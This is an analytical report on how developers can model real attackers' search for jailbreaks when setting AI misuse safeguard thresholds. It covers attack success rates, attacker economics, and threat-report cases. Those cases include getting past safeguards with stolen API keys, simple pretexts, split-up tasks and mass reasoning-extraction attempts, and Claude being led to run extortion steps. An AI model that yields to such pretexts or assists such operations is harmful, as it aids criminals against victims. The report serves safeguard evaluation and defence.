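# Modelling how real attackers search for jailbreaks when setting misuse safeguard thresholds

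## What a safeguard threshold is and why the attacker's budget matters

AI developers sell access to models that could help a customer break into a power company's network or work towards a chemical weapon. Misuse safeguards are meant to stop users from getting such help: they include refusal training, classifiers, access checks, monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model should have refused. Developers do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of its Claude models, Anthropic wrote that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model.

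A developer can make jailbreaks take more time or money to find, and how much is enough depends on the attacker. A safeguard that takes forty hours to beat will stop someone who gives up after an evening, but not a determined attacker with a free month. The evasion cost is the time or money needed to get a given number of harmful requests answered despite the safeguards. A safeguard threshold is the level of measured evasion cost, or of estimated risk, at which a developer releases, restricts or repairs a model.

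### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few harmful requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of them. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets an answer that the safeguards block only as a precaution and that would give an attacker little help.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious misuse takes many questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that keeps yielding accurate harmful information throughout a multi-step process. An attacker who has one doesn't need to start searching again at the next refusal, as they would with a narrow jailbreak.

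Researchers define a universal jailbreak differently, though. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) requires that the technique turn any question into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give, and that applying it be automatic or trivial. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four leading models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas of misuse. A technique that worked on 80% of chemical requests and nothing else would meet the second definition but not the first. What a developer means when it announces that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the definition it uses.

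### The layers of a safeguard

Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those that look harmful. Access checks verify users' identities so that someone with a banned account cannot simply open another. Developers also monitor past conversations for patterns of misuse, and Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly for this purpose. Developers ban accounts after repeated suspicious requests, and in serious cases they can also report the user to the police.

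Some measures act before or after all of these. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of current practice, includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on the ones it learns about.

The layers hinder an attacker in different ways. Refusal training and classifiers make each attempt less likely to work, while identity checks and bans make it harder to try at all. Patching doesn't change how hard it is to find a jailbreak the first time, but it shortens how long that jailbreak stays useful. A test that measures only how often prompts get through will miss most of what bans and patching contribute.

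### Three things people call a threshold

The blocking threshold is the score at which a classifier stops a request. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

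The release threshold is the evasion cost or risk level that a developer requires before it releases a model to the public. Clymer and colleagues express it as an amount of expected large-scale harm, T. Their hypothetical developer pays a red team (people who attack the safeguards on its behalf) to measure evasion cost, converts the result into expected harm with what they call an uplift model, and does not deploy if the expected harm exceeds T. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a numerical threshold is attractive because it allows transparent decisions about release and access. Companies are often less precise. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the aim as making universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce", but did not give a figure or specify whose budget the expense should exceed.

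The response threshold is the severity at which a reported jailbreak makes the developer act, by patching, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The industry had no agreed severity scale when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 over one reported jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works on. It also scores how easily someone can turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily someone can obtain it, which are both estimates of the attacker's effort.

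The release and response thresholds are the subject here. The blocking threshold matters for both because it helps determine how hard an attacker has to work.

### What a test score measures

Most tests of safeguards report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests on which an attack succeeds. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. At N = 100, a request counts the same whether one attempt succeeds or all 100 do.

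The rate also depends on what the tester accepts as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models, which anyone can download, and scored the answers in several ways. One family of attacks succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the scorer only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, but on 2.7% when another AI model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes on one model were translations of the request.

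In fixed-budget red-teaming, the tester chooses how many attempts, hours or dollars to allow before the attack stops. The smallest budget is a single attempt, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, describes single-attempt reporting as standard practice. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Among the models it added in November 2026, the chance for chemical misuse was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

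Timm and colleagues used a larger budget. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each model, and another 500 that experts had assembled from the same techniques. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of roughly $58 and $278 each. Neither the random search nor the experts found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

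Testing with a fixed budget allows a fair comparison between models, since every model faces the same attack. But the result does not reliably predict whether a particular attacker will get past a model's safeguards, because that attacker has a different budget.

### Why the budget decides the verdict

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The probability that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table gives this probability for a safeguard that lets through one attempt in a thousand and for one that lets through one in ten thousand.

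| Attempts | Chance of success if p = 0.1% | Chance of success if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A tester who makes ten attempts on the weaker safeguard will almost certainly see no failure and may well call the model safe, while a tester who makes 10,000 attempts on the same safeguard will call the model broken.

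The right-hand column shows the effect of better engineering. Every figure moves down a row, which means that the attacker has to do ten times the work for the same chance of success. How much misuse this prevents depends on how many attackers would do the original amount of work but not ten times as much. If all attackers stop at 50 attempts, the weaker safeguard already stops about 95% of them. If they all make 100,000 attempts, the improvement makes almost no difference.

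The unit of the budget matters too. At p = 0.1%, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average. That search would cost $10 if a script made each attempt for a cent, but it would take a person about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, at ten minutes per attempt.

Something like this happens with real models. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from Meta, without any jailbreak. In the main test, the AI judge counted no successes. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, with the same wording each time, the judge counted at least one success on half the requests. That 50% is probably too high, since some of the answers were incoherent or off topic and the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake. Even so, a refusal on the first try was weak evidence that the model would refuse the next 99 times.

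The calculation's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that near-identical prompts tend to fail together, and an adaptive attacker's chance of success will follow a different curve again. Totals from Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions show how far off the simple formula can be. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every participant had made the average number of attempts with that chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 (26%) did. Probably many people sent a few messages and left, while a skilled and persistent minority accounted for most of the successes.

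### How real attackers differ

Real attackers stop when they no longer think the search is worth the effort. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models an attacker who keeps trying until something works or N attempts run out, which is the usual assumption behind ASR@N. The tester chooses N in a test, but a real attacker sets their own search budget, which is the number of attempts and the time and money they will spend before giving up. The simple formula cannot explain why anyone gives up early, since with a known and constant p the thousandth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. People give up because repeated failure persuades them that p is lower than they had hoped, or because something else, often another model, looks easier. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for either of the two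 strongest models in their study by random search would cost more than $14,000, if one exists at all. Few attackers would pay that if a $58 search on Grok 4.5 got them the same help.

Attackers also learn. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% (385 out of 500) of those the experts assembled. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The experts had their knowledge before the search began, and the FAR.AI team left out methods that adjust an attack according to the target's replies, so an attacker who learns during the search could do better than these experts did.

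Attackers share what they find, so a jailbreak that took one person a month can take the next person a few minutes to copy. The formula leaves this out by treating every attacker as starting from nothing. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, some of the successful attacks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories that a simple web search turns up in about fifteen minutes. Selling jailbreaks has a similar effect, though the next attacker has to pay. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer itself buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay.

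The developer can also catch attackers. Failed attempts leave records, and after enough of them the attacker can lose an account or be visited by the police. Most tests leave this out because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time finding jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting the red team carry on, telling its members when they would have lost an account, and adding to their score the time needed to get a new one.

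Real attackers may stop early or get caught, which makes them less dangerous than the formula implies. They also learn and share, which makes them more dangerous. No single correction covers all four effects, and their relative sizes will differ between a bored teenager and a ransomware gang.

The work therefore starts with estimating what a jailbreak is worth to each kind of attacker, because that payoff limits the search budget. The next step is to check the estimate against records of what offenders have done with AI, which may contradict it. The evaluator then turns fixed-budget test results into an effort curve, which gives the chance of success for each amount of effort, and adjusts the curve for learning, sharing and detection. The developer can then set a release threshold by comparing attackers' budgets with the adjusted curve. After release, the developer needs the same estimates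 to decide how to respond when someone reports a jailbreak.

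## Estimate what a jailbreak is worth to each kind of attacker

An attacker who wants money will search for a jailbreak only while the expected reward exceeds the cost of searching. Part of what the attacker earns with a jailbroken model doesn't count towards that reward, because other tools would have brought it in anyway. The best of those alternatives is the attacker's outside option. What counts is the gain over the outside option, for as long as the technique keeps working:

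(monthly gain with the jailbreak − monthly gain from the outside option) × months the technique works > cost of the search

The cost includes the attacker's time, any paid access to the model and any accounts lost to bans. Dividing the left-hand side by the hourly value of the attacker's time gives the search budget in hours.

### A worked example

Suppose a jailbroken model would add $400 a month to a petty fraudster's income, and the technique would last two months before the developer blocked it. The fraudster can justify spending up to $800, or 20 hours at $40 an hour. A criminal group that would gain $50,000 a month over the same two months can justify $100,000, or 2,500 hours. A safeguard that takes 100 hours to beat would cost either of them $4,000 in time. It stops the fraudster, who would lose $3,200, but the group would still make a profit of $96,000.

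These numbers are invented, and the result for the fraudster depends heavily on the $40. Someone who values their time at less than $8 an hour would consider $800 worth 100 hours of work. A student without a job might well value their time that low.

How long the technique lasts matters just as much. If the developer blocked it after a week, the fraudster's budget would fall to about $93, or little more than two hours of searching, and the group's to about $11,700, or 290 hours. To make a 100-hour search unprofitable for the group, the developer would have to block the jailbreak within 2.4 days. Better alternatives also shrink the budget. If the fraudster could already earn $300 of the extra $400 with an open-weight model, only five hours of searching would be worthwhile.

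At the search costs Timm and colleagues measured, the fraudster's $800 would cover an average random search on either of the two weaker models they tested, but not on either of the two stronger ones. The group's $100,000 might be enough for all four.

### When the attacker doesn't know whether a jailbreak exists

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the search will succeed. Real attackers don't know this, and they bear the cost of searching even if they find nothing. At any point, another hour is worth it if the chance of success in that hour, multiplied by the value of the jailbreak, exceeds the cost of the hour.

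Suppose the fraudster thinks there is an 80% chance that the safeguard is weak, so that each hour has a 10% chance of success, and a 20% chance that nobody can beat it. The first hour is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × $800 = $64 and costs $40. Every failure makes it more likely that the safeguard is unbeatable. After 14 failed hours, the fraudster puts the chance that it is weak at about 48%. The next hour is worth about $38, which is less than it costs, so the fraudster gives up.

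The group starts with the same beliefs but stands to gain $100,000, so it keeps searching until it is more than 99.6% sure that the safeguard is unbeatable. That takes 66 hours without success, so a prize 125 times as large leads to less than five times as much searching.

The 2,500 hours are therefore an upper limit, and an attacker may stop far sooner. But the group stops at 66 hours only because it doubts that a jailbreak exists. If it heard that someone else had found one, it would keep going. News of a successful jailbreak can therefore lengthen other attackers' searches even if it contains no technical detail.

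### What criminals earn

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency. Public ledgers record those payments, so this is one of the easier crimes to measure. Chainalysis, in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, put total payments at $820 million in 2025. That was about 8% less than in 2024, although gangs claimed 50% more attacks, so revenue per claimed attack fell by nearly 40%.

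Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556, and that as many as 85 smaller, independent groups may now be active. If 85 groups shared the revenue equally, each would take in about $800,000 a month. A few of them probably take most of it, and they all have costs. Even so, the $50,000 a month in the example is only about 6% of that average, or slightly less than one median payment. A group could plausibly gain that much from a capable model, but these figures measure gangs' total revenue, not what a jailbreak would add.

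The totals also change after publication. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total may eventually pass $900 million, which would turn the 8% fall into a small rise. Ransomware payments leave public records, and the estimate still moved by about 10% in a year. The fraudster's $400 a month has no such records behind it, so it could be several times too high or too low.

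### Why many possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why careless internet users mostly escape harm. They cite a survey in which about 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates from the same period suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. Florêncio and Herley collected no new data. They proposed a model in which an attacker goes after a whole population at once, without knowing who is vulnerable:

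expected profit = (chance that the bank or other provider fails to stop the fraud) × (sum over all users of the chance that the attack works × the money it brings in) − cost of attacking them all

In one of their examples, 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password. An automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%, so an attacker gets into one account for every million people attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all reach the same account and each gets on average a hundredth of what is in it, so hardly anyone can make a living from the attack even though it works.

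Likewise, the gain in the break-even condition should be an average over everything criminals try with a jailbroken model, including the failures. If a model helps write a scam that earns $10,000 once in every hundred tries, each try is worth an average of $100 before costs. A jailbreak is also worth less to each fraudster if many find it at once and target the same victims.

### Attackers reuse what works

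An attacker who already has a working method may see little reason to look for another. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), an attacker pays a large fixed cost to develop an exploit, which is a working attack on a software flaw, and very little to keep using it. If a share θ of N machines has the flaw, the exploit can reach Nθe^(−λt) of them after time t, where λ is the rate at which owners install patches. The attacker develops a new exploit only when the extra machines it would reach justify the fixed cost.

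They tested the model on data that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers, for up to three years each. The analysis used 2.3 million observations, built from pairs of successive attacks on similar machines. In the most common kind of pair, both attacks targeted the same flaw, and attackers rarely used two different flaws in the same version of a program. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

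The results for server software were mixed. Internet Explorer was only an apparent exception. The researchers examined the two flaws responsible and found that the code for one exploit was largely a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second had taken almost no work to make.

The data are from 2013 or earlier, and the fullest version of the simple regression explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that there could be other explanations, such as that few people have the skill to write exploits or that attackers may have trouble finding suppliers.

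If jailbreakers behave in the same way, someone with a working universal jailbreak will stop searching until it fails. The number of new jailbreaks in a quiet month is then a poor measure of how many people would search after a patch. Patches to ordinary software can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable machines. An AI developer can change its service for all customers at once, so the attacker has to search again or go elsewhere. But if a small variation on the old jailbreak still works, the new search will take as little effort as the second Internet Explorer exploit.

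### Tedious work and cheap labour

Searching for a jailbreak can mean hours of failed prompts, and much of cybercrime is just as dull. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues conducted eleven interviews with people involved in running booter services, which knock websites or rival gamers offline for a fee, and studied posts from underground forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on support and maintenance, the kind of work any small internet company needs. Boredom led to burnout, and some services disappeared as a result.

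Many attackers may therefore abandon a search well before break-even because they can't stand any more of it. But the same research found that forum moderators often worked for around $20 a month, or for nothing. If a moderator worked 20 hours a month, that would be a dollar an hour, and a 100-hour search at that wage would cost $100. The fraudster who couldn't justify doing the work personally could easily afford to hire someone. An evaluator who prices attackers' time at a security professional's salary will overestimate how many of them a safeguard deters.

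Skill is easy to overestimate too. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, and argue that incentives encourage people to describe very ordinary events this way. Many offenders need little skill because a small budget lets them rent what others have built. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* describes how rented services have lowered the skill barrier to nearly zero.

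### How cheaper search makes small targets pay

Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many victims and concentrating on valuable ones. Herley, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many victims there are, from targeted attacks, which take work for each one. Because targeted attackers reach far fewer people, they need victims of above-average value. A language model could change this trade-off by doing the work for each victim.

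Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, examine this possibility with a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who has to spend $1,000 in advance needs at least several thousand potential victims to expect a profit. That implies a "profit per exploit", meaning the profit from each victim, of well under a dollar. At 25 cents each, for example, the attacker needs 4,000 victims to break even. If AI cut the initial cost to $100, 400 victims would be enough, and at $10, 40 would be. Programs with too few users to be worth attacking before would then become targets.

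The researchers tried this on 200 Chrome browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, read the code and reported possible flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. The model's fees came to $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, excluding the time people spent checking the reports and the work of turning a flaw into an attack.

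The team concluded that such attacks were not yet profitable. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for reports of the same type of flaw, so one in a tiny extension would be worth much less. But the researchers expected model prices to fall. GPT-4o-mini was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at finding passwords in emails. An estimate made now would need to use current models and prices.

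AI can also increase the profit from each victim. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and asked it to describe the people each employee wrote to. It identified one man who was having an affair, which a blackmailer could have used. Processing the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, too much for most attackers at the time. Mistakes matter little in this kind of crime, because if 10% of attempts fail when the model invents a flaw, the attacker loses about 10% of the value.

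This means an attacker's search budget for a jailbreak can grow while the safeguard stays the same. If a more capable model raised the fraudster's extra income from $400 to $2,000 a month, their budget would rise from 20 hours to 100, and the 100-hour safeguard would be barely enough to deter them. A developer therefore needs to re-estimate attackers' payoffs whenever it releases a more capable model.

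### The cost of acting on the answer

Getting an answer from the model is only part of the work, since the attacker still has to act on it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose a metric that takes this into account:

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harm, given the model's answer

The researchers assume that the probability falls as execution cost rises, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved in carrying out the harm. They had another model, gpt-oss-120b, rate severity and execution cost from 1 to 5, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

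In tests, models refused unlikely harms that are costly to carry out most reliably, and common, cheap ones least reliably. Among medium-severity requests, one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models complied with 34.4% of those in the cheapest category and none in the most expensive. But people mostly ask about cheap harms. The harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average cost ratings of 1.35 and 1.13, and the ratings in four standard test sets were about 1.5 times as high. A developer that relies on those test sets may overestimate how well its model resists everyday misuse.

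The team found that the refusal signal in a small Llama model's internal activity mostly grew stronger with severity but had no consistent relationship with cost. This suggests that the model reacted mainly to how bad a request sounded.

Strong refusals may still be the right choice for harms that are difficult to carry out but catastrophic, and a 1-to-5 severity scale is too crude to show this. Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of 1 to the easiest harms and 0.2 to the hardest. A mass-casualty weapon with severity 5 then scores 5 × 0.2 = 1, and a minor scam with severity 2 scores 2 × 1 = 2. The scam scores twice as high because the weapon's severity rating is only 2.5 times the scam's. Comparing such different harms requires measuring severity in a unit such as deaths or dollars lost.

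The break-even condition should also subtract execution cost from the attacker's gain. If acting on the model's answers cost the fraudster $150 a month, the $400 would fall to $250 and the search budget to 12.5 hours.

### Attackers who don't stop at break-even

The profit model leaves out attackers who aren't motivated by money. Carlini and colleagues list several other motives, including curiosity, which led to the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program. Another is ideology, which led hackers to deface the US Department of Justice's website in 1996. Other attackers want to disrupt a service or gather intelligence for a government.

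Thrill-seekers may respond to a stronger safeguard by trying harder. In their review of earlier research, Collier and colleagues describe motives that "persist regardless of failure, outlay, or risk". Some researchers argue that making a target harder can increase offending, because the challenge is attractive and success brings more status. If this is true of jailbreakers, announcing that nobody has beaten a safeguard will attract some of the people the developer hopes to discourage. However, the evidence concerns hackers in general, and the effect on jailbreaking could be small.

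The break-even condition still applies to states that steal money, but it gives them an enormous budget. North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, roughly 59% of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). A jailbreak that increased this haul by 0.1% would be worth $2 million a year, or 50,000 hours of work at $40 an hour. If a state wants military secrets or the ability to shut down a power grid, it may be impossible to put a meaningful price on a jailbreak.

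Carlini and colleagues set states aside because states already had the resources they needed, and the models of early 2025 were unlikely to add much. That assumption needs rechecking for each stronger model.

For attackers like these, it makes more sense to estimate how much time they can spend than what a jailbreak is worth to them. An ideologue with ten free hours a week who keeps searching for a year will spend 520 hours. Five full-time government employees will spend about 2,600 hours in three months. Profit-seekers have limited time too. A gang that could justify 2,500 hours may have only one person to spare, so a profit-seeker's search budget is the smaller of the hours they can justify and the hours they have.

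### Types of attacker

The table collects these estimates. M marks an entry based on data or published research, and G marks a guess. The types of attacker overlap in practice. Chainalysis found that criminals and state-linked hackers share infrastructure.

| Attacker | Motive | Skill | Money | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrill-seeker | Challenge and status (M) | Mostly low, occasionally very high (M) | Tens of dollars (G) | Weeks of evenings, even without success (G) |
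| Petty fraudster | Profit (M) | Low, but can rent tools (M) | Hundreds of dollars (G) | About 20 hours (G) |
| Hired helper | Small income or perks (M) | Low (M) | Around $20 a month for forum moderators (M) | Long, until boredom sets in (G) |
| Ransomware group | Profit (M) | Mixed, with some specialists (G) | Nearly $10 million a year in average revenue (M, with an uncertain number of groups) | Up to 2,500 hours (G) |
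| Ideologue or terrorist | A cause (M) | Varies widely (G) | Savings and donations (G) | Hundreds of hours (G) |
| State team | Secrets, sabotage or revenue (M) | High (G) | Up to billions of dollars; North Korea stole $2 billion in 2025 (M) | Years (G) |

The column on patience matters most for a safeguard threshold, and it consists entirely of guesses. An evaluator can vary the guesses to see which ones affect the decision. Suppose the fraudster's monthly gain and the value of the fraudster's time could each be three times higher or lower than in the example. The search budget could then be anywhere from about 2 to 180 hours, so a 100-hour safeguard might or might not be enough. With the same uncertainty, the group's budget ranges from about 280 to 22,500 hours, and the safeguard fails across the whole range as long as the group believes a jailbreak exists. Better data about petty fraudsters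 could therefore change the verdict on this safeguard, but data about the group's finances probably wouldn't.

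## Check the estimate against what offenders do with AI

The column on patience contains only guesses, but we can partly check them against records of real misuse. AI companies publish reports on people they have caught, and researchers study the forums where criminals exchange tools and advice. Offenders seem to work harder at getting accounts than at finding clever prompts.

### Threat reports from 2026

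Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so they aren't typical. Several of the attackers used stolen API keys, which let their programs use someone else's paid AI account.

| Who acted | How they dealt with the safeguards | What Claude contributed |
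|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Anthropic describes no jailbreak | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it; the spies targeted more than 20 organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks | Nearly all the work in one series of thefts; another breach took only hours |
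| One French-speaking hacktivist | Worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys | Helped develop a new attack on WordPress sites; the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Iranian malware developer | Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the developer broke the work up | Spyware and phishing pages |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Hid their purpose and spread the work over many sessions; Claude still blocked many requests | Guidance software for a rocket, whose test flight apparently failed |
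| Dating-app company in China | Presented the deception as ordinary role play | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks, sent as more than 4,700 invented people |

Anthropic mentions no jailbreak in its accounts of the spies, the extortionists or the hacktivist. Claude may have helped them without one, since much of an intrusion is scanning, scripting and sorting data, which legitimate security staff also do. All six operations used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable and best-protected models, though customers could use Fable for only part of the period.

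The company found these and similar cases in different ways. Its own investigators uncovered the weapons work. In a biology case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the follow-up investigation led to a whole platform of users. Outside researchers told Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

Google's investigators sometimes start with the victim instead. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one such case, in which a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an automated attack from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The attack collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

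Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, based on the code's textbook formatting and invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini, so it could not look up the criminals' prompts. They may have used a difficult jailbreak, an easy one or none.

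The deception in the prompts Google could see was often simple. One state-linked group told Gemini to act as a security expert examining a router. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that other state-sponsored hackers posed as students in a hacking competition in 2025. Anyone can write such a pretext in a minute or two. In early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no breakthrough that let attackers bypass the core security of leading models.

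Other state-linked groups put their effort into getting and managing accounts. One tried to use a script that automatically registers paid accounts, gets past the sign-up checks and cancels immediately. Another used tools that pool many accounts, so that a ban on one wouldn't necessarily interrupt its work. An evaluator who counts only hours spent on prompts will miss much of the effort such groups are willing to make.

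The largest published count comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) used AI to write malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This group is much broader than the selected case studies, but it includes only people Anthropic caught.

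### The extortion and espionage cases of 2025

OpenAI's cases from 2025 mostly involved offenders who added AI to what they already did. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. Two cases that Anthropic published the same year went further.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. The operators had told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Claude mainly coordinated ordinary open-source hacking tools on a large scale. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate.

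HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes the extortion case from August 2025, in which one criminal operation targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for nearly every stage. Claude chose which data to steal and analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

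By September 2026 Anthropic had seen attackers in every class it investigated use the approach from the espionage case. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of that approach. The hacktivist in the table ran a campaign that would previously have needed a team.

Small attackers therefore probably have more to gain than before, so they can justify searching longer for a jailbreak. They may not need one, though, since the hacktivist apparently didn't.

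### When a safeguard holds

Cases in which a safeguard held are more useful than successful attacks for estimating offenders' budgets, but companies describe fewer of them. An offender who gives up after fifty attempts has shown how many they were willing to make, whereas one who succeeds on the fifth has shown only that they were willing to make at least five.

In the clearest example from Anthropic's account, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Zhipu had skilled staff and plenty of money, but it still chose easier targets over a longer search for a way around Fable's safeguards.

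A scientist planning bird flu experiments did something similar. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientist meant any harm, and estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help. The classifiers limited how much Claude contributed to the project but didn't stop it.

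The platform that Anthropic discovered through the blocked grant application automated the switch. Its developer set it up to send a competitor's more permissive model the prompts that Claude would refuse. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

But one AI lab did search systematically. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the private reasoning Claude produces before it answers. Claude rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

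Making that many attempts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 2,000 hours, but a script needs far less time. The lab's payoff was unusual because it was trying to copy a model rather than get help with an attack, but a state team could search for a jailbreak in the same way. A test that stops after 100 attempts would give little evidence of how well a safeguard would withstand the lab or a state team.

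### What forum users say and do

Forum studies draw on what criminals write to each other, so they can include offenders no AI company has noticed, whereas company reports start with accounts that somebody flagged.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) searched discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, for 32 AI-related expressions and found matches in 271 posts (0.40%) and 831 comments (0.27%). The hacking board accounted for 62% of these, and most of the matches were names of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Keyword counts are a rough measure of use, because the earliest matches date from 2018, long before ChatGPT, and a fraudster can use a chatbot every day without mentioning it on the forum.

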